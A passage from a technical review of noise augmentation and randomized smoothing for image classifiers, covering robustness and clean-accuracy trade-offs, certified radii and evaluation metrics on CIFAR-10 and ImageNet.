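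With strong blur, accuracy on blurred images rose from about 20% to above 80% once 10 to 20% of the training images were blurred. On clean images, networks trained with mild blur stayed near 92%, but for the two stronger levels the paper reports a "drop around 20%". This could mean a fall of 20 points or a fall to 20%, and either would be a far larger loss than salt-and-pepper noise caused. The loss probably occurs at the highest shares of blurred training images, because the paper also concludes that disturbing 10% of images is enough for robustness without harming clean accuracy. At a share of 100%, the training set contains no sharp images.

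### Test disturbances of another kind

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise and tested it on many other corruptions. For each training image, they drew the noise's standard deviation σ at random between zero and a maximum. The table gives accuracies averaged over five severities.

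| Maximum training σ | Shot noise | Pixelation | Fog | Low contrast | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 59.3% | 74.0% | 90.4% | 92.2% | 76.3% |
| 0.1 | 91.8% | 89.0% | 71.5% | 58.9% | 81.2% |
| 0.4 | 84.6% | 81.2% | 51.8% | 41.5% | 74.7% |

Training with noise of up to 0.1 greatly improved accuracy on images with shot noise or pixelation but seriously reduced it on images with fog or low contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 19.4%. This is probably because the network learned to ignore small differences between pixels, and fog and low contrast make the meaningful differences that small. With noise of up to 0.4, average accuracy across all corruptions was lower than with no training noise. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports the same pattern, with large gains on noise and losses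 on weather and digital corruptions.

A small change to the noise can undo much of the benefit of training on it. Ford and colleagues trained the network Inception v3 on ImageNet with noise of up to 0.4. This raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% on test images to which they added Gaussian noise directly, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the published ImageNet-C images, which have the same kind of noise but also light JPEG compression. At the strongest noise setting, the noise-trained network was right 57% of the time without compression and 10% with it, although people can hardly see the difference. Testing with the same kind of noise used in training can therefore greatly overstate how well a network will handle a real camera's noise.

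### From noise errors to adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues also connect errors under random noise with adversarial examples. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance d from a clean image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part has standard deviation σ however many pixels there are. The error rate under noise is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is again the area under the bell curve, and so

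d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the noise typically has a length of 0.1 · √3072 = 5.54. An attacker can therefore cause an error with a change less than one twentieth as long as the typical noise.

Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level σ that causes errors 1% of the time and used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance they found was close to the formula's prediction. The attack gives only an upper limit on the distance, so the nearest errors may be somewhat closer. For images that already contain noise, the median distance to the nearest error is provably at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), whatever the boundary's shape, as long as the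 error rate μ is below one half.

The formula shows why noise injection gives only modest protection against attacks. Cutting the error rate at σ = 0.1 from 1% to 0.1% increases the distance to the boundary only from 0.23 to 0.31. The link between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks has exceptions. An adversarially trained MNIST network that withstands small attacks correctly classified only 78.2% of digits with Gaussian noise of 0.3, while a standard network correctly classified 96.9%. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a boundary that is far from flat.

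Measuring accuracy on noisy inputs can also help check claimed defences with little computation. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had later failed against better attacks, and none had improved accuracy under Gaussian noise.

### Keeping part of the training set clean

On ImageNet, Ford and colleagues added noise to every training image. Clean accuracy fell steadily as the maximum σ rose.

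| Maximum training σ | Clean accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images | Noisy accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91.5% | 75.9% | not given |
| 0.1 | 90.8% | 75.5% | 73.9% |
| 0.2 | 89.9% | 75.2% | 70.9% |
| 0.4 | 87.7% | 74.2% | 65.2% |
| 0.8 | 84.6% | 72.4% | 54.0% |

The test noise grows from row to row, so the last column does not show that more training noise makes a network less robust. In the second column, clean accuracy on the training images fell by 6.9 points, about twice the loss on test images, so the network was not overfitting. It fitted even the clean versions of its training images less well, presumably because part of its capacity or training time went to the noise.

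Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, lost much less clean accuracy. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, adding Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 (on pixel values from 0 to 1) to half of each batch. Clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.9%, and average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Part of that gain comes from testing on the type of noise used in training, because ImageNet-C includes Gaussian noise. Excluding the noise corruptions from the test, accuracy still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%.

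Ford and colleagues' network lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy at a maximum σ of 0.4 and gained only 3.9 points on the same compressed benchmark. One possible reason for the difference is that Rusak and colleagues kept half of each batch clean, which *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* also describes as a simple fix for plain noise training. But Rusak and colleagues also used a different architecture, started from a trained network and kept σ fixed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the clean images.

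The ResNet-50 lost only 0.2 points of clean accuracy at σ = 0.5, even though it had to give the same answer for two very different versions of the same picture. Alfadly and colleagues suggest that this requirement is why strong noise lowers clean accuracy, but a large network seems able to learn both versions if it sees enough of each.

Clean and noisy images can also be kept in separate batches. Wiemann and colleagues alternate between clean and noisy passes, but the size of the training steps can jump at each switch. Their method therefore rescales the noisy steps to 0.4 times the size of the last clean ones, which also gives noisy images less influence on the weights. The best kind of noise depended on the architecture. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, which build their answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels, gained more from salt-and-pepper noise, while vision transformers,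 which compare distant parts of a picture from the start, gained more from Gaussian noise. The researchers explain that each noise counteracts the network's own bias, which is towards local detail in convolutional networks and towards misleading large-scale patterns in vision transformers.

*Ditch the Denoiser* (2025) trains networks without labels, first on denoised images and then on noisy ones, and measures how accurately a simple classifier can use what they learned. Replacing 2% or 10% of the noisy images with clean ones generally lowered that accuracy. The paper attributes the drop to the networks representing clean, denoised and noisy images differently, so that adding a few clean images increases the mismatch.

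### Noise in patches

Training can also keep some clean material by altering only part of each image. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) builds on two common methods. Cutout replaces a random square of the image with the dataset's average colour, which raises clean accuracy but not robustness to noise. Adding Gaussian noise to the whole image raises robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

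The Patch Gaussian method picks a random point in the image and marks a square of W by W pixels around it, cut off at the image's edges. It then draws a standard deviation σ at random between zero and a maximum, adds Gaussian noise only to the pixels in the square, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. A very large square gives ordinary Gaussian noise, and a very high σ gives roughly Cutout, because the noise hides the square's contents. The best setting on CIFAR-10 was W = 25 with σ up to 1.0. The images are 32 pixels wide and the square often extends past the edge, so it covers about 40% of the image on average.

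Gontijo Lopes and colleagues chose the settings by first fixing a minimum clean accuracy. Among the networks that reached it, they took the one whose accuracy dropped least on average over six noise levels from 0.1 to 1.0. If none reached it, they normally took the network with the highest clean accuracy. The table gives the main results. Mean corruption error is relative to the standard Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and to the standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and lower is better.

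| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Mean corruption error | The same without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 (CIFAR-10) | Standard | 96.2% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Gaussian | 94.1% | 0.887 | 0.995 |
| | Patch Gaussian | 96.6% | 0.797 | 0.858 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | Standard | 76.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Gaussian | 75.6% | 0.898 | 0.991 |
| | Patch Gaussian | 76.0% | 0.872 | 0.969 |
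| ResNet-200 (ImageNet) | Standard | 78.6% | 0.881 | 0.883 |
| | Gaussian, σ up to 0.1 | 78.7% | 0.795 | 0.881 |
| | Gaussian, σ up to 0.2 | 78.1% | 0.784 | 0.874 |
| | Patch Gaussian | 78.7% | 0.736 | 0.818 |

On CIFAR-10, whole-image noise helped almost entirely against the noise corruptions, while Patch Gaussian also helped against the others. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues attribute this to whole-image noise making the early layers filter out fine detail, including detail that helps on clean images. Networks trained with noisy patches still learn to use fine detail, they argue, because it helps on the clean part of each image. To test this, they removed everything except fine detail from the test images. Networks trained with Patch Gaussian then did about as well as standard ones, and those trained with whole-image noise did worse.

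The pattern also held for locating objects in the COCO photo collection. On clean photographs, the detector's average precision was 33.2% with standard training, 29.3% with whole-image noise and 34.2% with patches. Under noise of 0.25, both kinds of noise training raised it from 11.6% to 26.1%.

### Model size and the claim to escape the trade-off

Patch Gaussian does not remove the trade-off for every network. It lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 0.4 points, contrary to the paper's title. The selection rule allowed this loss because it set the minimum clean accuracy for ResNet-50 at 76.0%, below the standard network's 76.4%. A higher minimum might have led to a milder setting with a smaller loss. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues claim that both accuracies improve only for networks that are large for their dataset, such as ResNet-200 on ImageNet.

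On ResNet-200, however, plain Gaussian noise of up to 0.1 did not reduce clean accuracy either, so there was no trade-off at that level. When the maximum rose to 0.2, clean accuracy fell by 0.5 points. Patch Gaussian achieved a lower corruption error on this network at the same clean accuracy. This shifts the trade-off curve outwards, which is useful but is a weaker claim than escaping the trade-off.

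The differences in clean accuracy are also small. The gain on CIFAR-10 and the loss on ResNet-50 are both 0.4 points, about one and a half standard errors if one treats each test as using separate images. The researchers applied the minimum to clean test accuracy itself, which may make the selected networks look slightly better than they are. The improvements in corruption error are much larger and more convincing.

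A larger network reduced the clean accuracy lost to noise on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, training with whole-image noise lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.8 points but did not lower ResNet-200's. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the Wide ResNet's accuracy by 2.1 points and that of a higher-capacity network, Shake-Shake, by 2.2. Experiments by Ford and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on whether the smaller network can already fit noisy training images. On ImageNet, noise lowered accuracy even on the training images, so extra capacity could help. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet trained with noise of 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. It already had enough capacity to fit the training images, so a larger network alone would not be expected to solve the poor generalization.

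### Varied and learned noise

Rusak and colleagues compared training at a single noise level of 0.5 with training at five levels between 0.08 and 0.38, the levels of the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Training at five levels preserved clean accuracy at 76.1% and reached nearly the same average accuracy on ImageNet-C, 49.2%. But when the noise corruptions were excluded from the average, it reached 45.2%, against 47.1% for the single level. The single level was stronger than any of the five, so strength may explain the difference as well as variety does.

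Rusak and colleagues then trained a second, small network to generate the noise that does the most damage. This generator turns random numbers into noise for each pixel separately, and the noise always has the same overall length. Training alternates between updating the generator to raise the classifier's loss and updating the classifier to lower it. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from earlier versions so that the classifier stays robust to them. The researchers periodically replace the generator with a new one trained from scratch. Without noise from earlier versions, accuracy on ImageNet-C was about 2 points lower.

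| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Median noise length that causes an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.2% | 39.0 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 74.8 |
| Learned noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 136.7 |

The last column gives the length of Gaussian noise at which the network first misclassifies a typical test image. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, these lengths correspond to σ values of roughly 0.10, 0.19 and 0.35. Training with learned noise more than tripled the noise the network could tolerate, while clean accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the standard model's.

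The trade-off returned when the researchers let the generator relate neighbouring pixels and added training pictures repainted in random artistic styles. Compared with learned noise alone, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose 1.5 points to 52.6%, but clean accuracy fell 1.9 points to 74.1%.

Noise training did not make the classifiers adversarially robust. Under an attack that could change each pixel by only a thousandth of its range, accuracy was 18.1% for the standard model, 28.1% after Gaussian training and 28.6% after training with learned noise. An adversarially trained network reached 58.5%, but its clean accuracy was only 60.5%. In another comparison by Rusak and colleagues, adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%. Ford and colleagues had found that it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.3% to 80.9%, so the benefit of adversarial training for ordinary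 corruptions depends on the dataset and the method.

### Blending images as well as adding noise

Combining noise with a method that raises clean accuracy can offset the accuracy lost to the noise. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, for example 70% cat and 30% truck, and manifold mixup blends activations inside the network instead of the images. *Noisy Feature Mixup* (Lim, Erichson and colleagues, 2021) combines this approach with noise. Each training step selects a random layer, which can be the input, and passes two batches through the network up to that layer. It blends their activations and labels in the same random proportion, then adds Gaussian noise to the activations and multiplies them by random factors close to 1. The remaining layers process the result, and the weights are updated as usual. The method adds no noise during prediction.

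The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy (σ = 0.3) | Accuracy with 10% salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| Noise only | 94.4% | 71.2% | 64.9% |
| Manifold mixup | 95.7% | 67.6% | 57.6% |
| CutMix | 96.3% | 32.4% | 54.7% |
| Noisy Feature Mixup | 95.4% | 83.0% | 73.3% |

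Noisy Feature Mixup is 0.8 points more accurate than the standard model on clean images and almost 27 points more accurate under Gaussian noise. It is 0.3 points less accurate on clean images than manifold mixup, which is the same method without noise. Here, blending raises clean accuracy and adding noise slightly reduces the gain. On CIFAR-100, however, clean accuracy rose from 79.7% with manifold mixup to 80.9% with Noisy Feature Mixup.

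Clean accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of a classifier. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, tied for the best clean accuracy of all the methods that Lim and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise was 24 points lower than the standard model's.

### Corruption benchmarks in 2026

Recent work often starts from large models, such as the widely used CLIP, that learned from images and captions and can classify pictures without training on the target dataset. CLIP's broad training data has not made it robust to noise. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP averages 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C, with 55.0% under brightness changes but only 13.0% under Gaussian noise.

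Test-time adaptation uses the unlabelled images such a model receives to adjust it during use. The method in *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) raises CLIP's accuracy from 61.1% to 77.9% on CIFAR-10-C, from 35.8% to 53.3% on CIFAR-100-C and from 24.5% to 36.1% on ImageNet-C. These figures are not directly comparable with those for ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's labels. Adaptation can also improve accuracy on one type of corruption while reducing it on another. TDA, an earlier method compared in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, raised CLIP's accuracy on pixelated images from 33.0% to 38.8% but lowered it under Gaussian noise from 13.0% to 9.6%.

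In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of everyday edits, such as JPEG compression and changes in brightness. The edits changed the models' internal descriptions of the images and lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on them. Further training improved robustness, and Liu and colleagues report that it did not make the models less useful.

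## Randomized smoothing: noise in both training and prediction

The networks in the previous section were trained with noise but classified each test image once. Randomized smoothing also adds noise at prediction, classifying many noisy copies of an input and returning the most common answer. A short calculation proves that no change to the input below a certain size can alter that answer, a guarantee that training with noise doesn't give on its own. The method lowers accuracy on undisturbed images because the network classifies only noisy copies of them.

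### From votes to a guarantee

Earlier versions of randomized smoothing had looser guarantees. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee for Gaussian noise, and most later work uses their procedure.

The developer first trains a network f, the base classifier, on images with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g gives the answer that f is most likely to give under noise of the same strength:

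g(x) = the class c with the highest Pr[f(x + ε) = c], where ε is Gaussian noise of level σ.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common answer, A.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the answer A. The copies must be new because A had an advantage among the first 100.
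3. From this count, calculate a lower limit on p_A, the probability that f answers A under noise. The method allows this limit to be too high at most once in 1,000 times.
4. If the limit is above ½, return A and a certified radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_B is an upper limit on the probability of any other class, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.32 at σ = 0.25 and 1.28 at σ = 1. No change to the input shorter than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. "Shorter" refers to Euclidean length, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of length 1 could turn one pixel value from black to white, or shift 1,000 values by about 8/255 each.

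Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This is the formula that Ford and colleagues used for the distance to a flat decision boundary. For an ordinary network it is an approximation, but for the vote it is a guarantee. To prove it, Cohen and colleagues fix a change of length ‖δ‖ and look for the base classifier that suffers most from it, among all those that answer A with probability p_A. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Afterwards it still answers A with probability

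Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which exceeds ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, for example, a change of length 0.2 leaves A with at least 68% of the votes. Every other base classifier with the same p_A does at least as well, whatever the shape of its boundary.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the simplified formula gives no certificate when p_A is ½ or less, even if A is far ahead of every other class. For example, if A gets 45% of the votes and the runner-up gets 10%, the full formula certifies a radius of 0.58 at σ = 1.

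*Certified accuracy* at radius r is the share of test inputs that the procedure classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, it is a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's astuteness at radius r.

### Why the noise level sets the balance

Doubling σ would double the radius if p_A stayed the same, but stronger noise hides detail, which lowers p_A. Suppose that f classifies 99% of an image's noisy copies correctly at σ = 0.25, which gives a radius of 0.58. At σ = 1, f would have to classify at least 72% correctly to keep that radius. If f classified fewer than half correctly, the procedure could not certify the right answer at any radius, and the image would count as an error even without an attack.

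Smoothing most harms classes that occupy a small or narrow region of the input space. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that for such regions the certified radius grows with σ at first, then shrinks to zero. Smoothing can therefore remove a class completely, as with the narrow stripe in the earlier example, even if the base classifier classifies all its clean examples correctly.

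Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit on p_A is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. This explains the zeros in the 2019 results for ImageNet, where the base classifier was a ResNet-50:

| Noise level (σ) | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
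| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

Each figure comes from 500 images, so its standard error is about 2 points. A standard ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of about 76%, so the loss at radius zero is about 9, 19 and 32 points for the three noise levels. Most of this loss seems to come from the noise in prediction. Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50, also trained with noise of σ = 0.5, lost almost no accuracy when it classified clean images directly.

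Cohen and colleagues kept the prediction noise at 0.5 and varied the training noise. Certified accuracy was highest when the two matched, and training with too little noise lowered it more than training with too much.

Larger images tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information and their noise partly averages out. Cohen and colleagues prove that doubling an image's width and height allows twice the σ and twice the radius with the same predictions. This gain is limited, because a change of twice the length, spread evenly over four times as many pixels, alters each pixel by the same amount as before.

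Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds in 2019. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near each input, and reports certification almost ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10 it reports 81.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it tested. These radii are sums of absolute pixel changes, so they are not comparable with the Euclidean radii above. The results depend on how well the linear approximation fits the network, which is a weaker basis than counted votes.

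### Three numbers called clean accuracy

Papers on smoothing use "clean accuracy" or "standard accuracy" for three different quantities:

- the base network's accuracy on undisturbed images, with no noise and no vote
- the accuracy of the smoothed classifier's vote when the original image is undisturbed
- certified accuracy at radius zero, which counts every abstention as an error

The first can be much higher than the other two, and it doesn't describe the classifier that a user of smoothing would run.

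Certifying a radius takes more evidence than returning an answer without one. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure only has to establish that the top class beats the runner-up, while certification has to establish that the top class gets more than half of all votes. The table gives the prediction results on ImageNet at σ = 0.25.

| Noisy copies per image | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
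| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Cohen and colleagues equate the smoothed classifier's standard accuracy with its certified accuracy at radius zero, which was 67%. Voting with 10,000 copies gave an accuracy 2 points higher. Voting with 100 copies takes 0.15 seconds per image, and increasing the number to 10,000 removed 11 points of abstentions but added only 4 points of right answers. But an attacker can make the procedure abstain with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, by making the votes for the top two classes nearly equal.

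These measures can also move in opposite directions. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested a method that removes the noise from each copy before classifying it. Taking five votes per noisy copy instead of one raised certified accuracy at radius zero but lowered clean accuracy. The paper explains that the extra votes concentrate the predictions on the leading class. That class is usually right on easy images, so more of them pass the threshold for a certificate. It is more often wrong on hard images, which would explain the lower clean accuracy.

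*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by reporting the accuracy lost to smoothing separately from the certificates. Its classifier takes both an image and a text. With noise in the image alone, accuracy fell from 100% to 91.9% at σ = 0.5 and to 88.6% at σ = 1. Randomly replacing words throughout the text lowered accuracy much more, to 3.8% at the highest replacement rate. At the same rate, replacing words only in a suffix added to the text gave an accuracy of 88.8%.

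### A denoiser in front of a standard classifier

The base classifier f must be accurate on noisy images. In *denoised smoothing*, f combines two networks, a denoiser that cleans each noisy copy and a standard classifier that labels the result, so the standard classifier doesn't have to learn to handle noise. The guarantee still holds because it applies to any f.

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) trained denoisers either to restore the original pixels or to make the classifier give the cleaned copy the same answer as the original image. The second method worked better on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, smoothing a standard ResNet-50 without a denoiser gave a certified accuracy of 4%. Adding a denoiser raised this to 33%, or 31% if the developer couldn't look inside the classifier. A ResNet-50 trained on noise reached 52% in the same comparison, so the denoisers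 of 2020 made smoothing possible without retraining the classifier but did not reduce the accuracy lost to smoothing.

Better denoisers changed this. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. They matched the model's noise level to σ, ran it once on each noisy copy and gave the result to BEiT, a large classifier with a clean accuracy of 88.6%. They did not train either network further.

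| Noise level (σ) | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

Part of the improvement over 2019 comes from the stronger classifier, which was also trained on additional data. The drop from the base network's own clean accuracy is a fairer measure of smoothing's effect on accuracy. This drop is about 6, 12 and 29 points at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, compared with 9, 19 and 32 in 2019. The denoiser thus avoided a good part of the loss at the two lower noise levels, but little of it at σ = 1.

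The break-even share of attacked inputs, above which smoothing at σ = 0.25 gives higher overall accuracy than the standard model, also fell, from about 16% with the 2019 classifier to about 8% with the 2022 one. These figures assume that the standard models score almost 0% under attacks of length 0.5, as Carlini and colleagues note modern classifiers often do. The true shares may be lower, because certified accuracy is only a lower limit on accuracy under attack.

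Carlini and colleagues found that training a denoiser on many noise levels improved its results even at a single level. They trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and measured a classifier's accuracy on the denoised images. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range. The compromise in the earlier two-feature example doesn't arise here, because the developer adds the noise and can give the denoiser the exact noise level as an input.

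Under heavy noise, even a good denoiser can only estimate the original image. Running the diffusion model once gives a blurred but mostly faithful image, while running it in many small steps gives a sharp image with some new detail that may belong to another class. A multi-step version that adds no fresh noise did better, raising a Wide ResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1. However, it runs the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy instead of once, which adds a lot of computation because each certificate requires thousands of copies.

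Cleaned images also differ slightly from the photographs the classifier was trained on. When Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned the Wide ResNet on cleaned CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy at σ = 0.25 rose from 83.8% to 85.9% at radius zero and from 55.7% to 63.8% at radius 0.5. This mismatch therefore caused some of the apparent trade-off. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also trains the classifier to be robust to the denoiser's errors.

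### A noise level for each input

The σ that gives the largest certified radius varies from image to image. But a developer can't just choose the best σ for each input, because an attacker's change to the input might also change the choice. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant within the certified radius, and they use a second smoothed classifier to keep it constant there.

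This second classifier, the estimator, takes copies of the image with noise of σ = 1 and chooses a noise level of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by vote. This vote has a certified radius R_σ, within which no attack can change the chosen level. The main classifier then votes on the image's class using copies with noise at that level, and its vote has a certified radius R_c. The final radius is the smaller of the two, so if R_σ is 0.4 and R_c is 0.9, the final radius is 0.4. The two votes share the permitted error rate of 0.1%.

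To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues calculate the radius R that each noise level gives on every training image. They set target weights proportional to exp(R), so that training penalizes a harmless mistake less than a serious one. Radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 give targets of 14%, 71% and 14%, while radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give almost equal targets.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The results at fixed noise levels use a diffusion denoiser and a standard classifier. Multiscale is an earlier method that uses the largest noise level at which it can certify each input.

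| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.25 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| Dual, same classifier as fixed | 68.3% | 41.3% | 29.0% | 12.7% | 3.5% |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

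Sun and colleagues report that the dual method improves on Multiscale by 15.6% and 20.0% at radii 0.5 and 0.75. These are relative gains, equal to about 6 percentage points each. At radius zero, the dual method is 6 points worse than Multiscale. Even after fine-tuning, it also trails a fixed σ of 0.5 at every radius in the table up to 1.25, but unlike the fixed level, it can certify some images at radius 2. The same pattern holds on ImageNet. A fixed σ of 0.5 scored 74.4% at radius zero and 52.4% at radius 1, compared with 74.0% and 48.0% for the fine-tuned dual method. At radius 2, the dual method reached 17.0%, while the fixed level certified nothing.

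The estimator is probably one reason for the shortfall, because it has to choose a noise level using very noisy copies of the image, and an uncertain choice reduces the final radius. The dual method worked better with a narrower choice of levels. With only 0.25 and 0.5 available and no fine-tuning, it reached 78.4% accuracy at radius zero on CIFAR-10, almost 5 points more than the fixed level of 0.5, and stayed within 3 points of that level's accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1.25. This improves the trade-off at small radii, but the method loses all certificates at radius 1.75 and beyond. It also takes about 60% longer than ordinary smoothing to certify an image.

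### What the average certified radius hides

Many papers summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, counting the radius as zero for every misclassified input. This average equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so a gain in certified accuracy at large radii can outweigh a loss at radius zero.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a constant classifier can have a larger average certified radius than a perfectly accurate one. On a task with two equally common classes, the constant classifier is right half the time, and its predictions on noisy copies of an input always agree. At σ = 1 with 200 copies per input, its average radius is 0.913. A classifier that answers correctly on 90% of the noisy copies of every input is always right by majority vote, but its average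 radius is 0.909. With 100 copies, the second classifier has the larger average radius, 0.756 to 0.750, so the ranking depends on the number of copies. With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the larger average radius, which grows without limit as copies are added.

The average certified radius favours easy inputs because Φ⁻¹ rises very steeply near 1. At σ = 1, increasing p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as increasing it from 0 to 0.76. Increasing it from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing, because the prediction is still not certified.

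To test whether this bias explained published progress, Sun and colleagues designed a training method that exploits it. After initial training with noise, the method discards images with a low p_A, shows the easiest ones more often and searches for noise that still causes errors on them. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, and CAT-RS is the best earlier method by average radius.

| Training | Average radius | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
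|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The average radius rose by 35% while accuracy at radius zero fell by more than 9 points. Sun and colleagues point out that a face recognition system trained in this way could score well without ever learning some people's faces. But the method did bring gains at large radii, and a developer who expects strong attacks might accept the loss. At σ = 0.25, discarding hard images alone left accuracy at radius zero almost unchanged, at 81.2% compared with 81.3%, while the search for harmful noise alone lowered it to 76.7%.

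Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 conference papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that seven claimed the best results so far based on average radius, without improving certified accuracy at every radius. They recommend reporting the distribution of p_A over the test set or, if all methods use the same number of samples, the best certified accuracy that any noise level gives at each radius. The second option shows what a training method can achieve when the developer knows the size of the attacks in advance, but there may be no single classifier that reaches all the values. In Carlini and colleagues' results, the best accuracies at radii 0, 1 and 2 are 82.8%, 54.3% and 29.5%, and each requires a different σ. A developer who chooses σ = 1 to get 29.5% at radius 2 gets 60.0% at radius 0.

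## Noise in weights and activations: analog chips and language models

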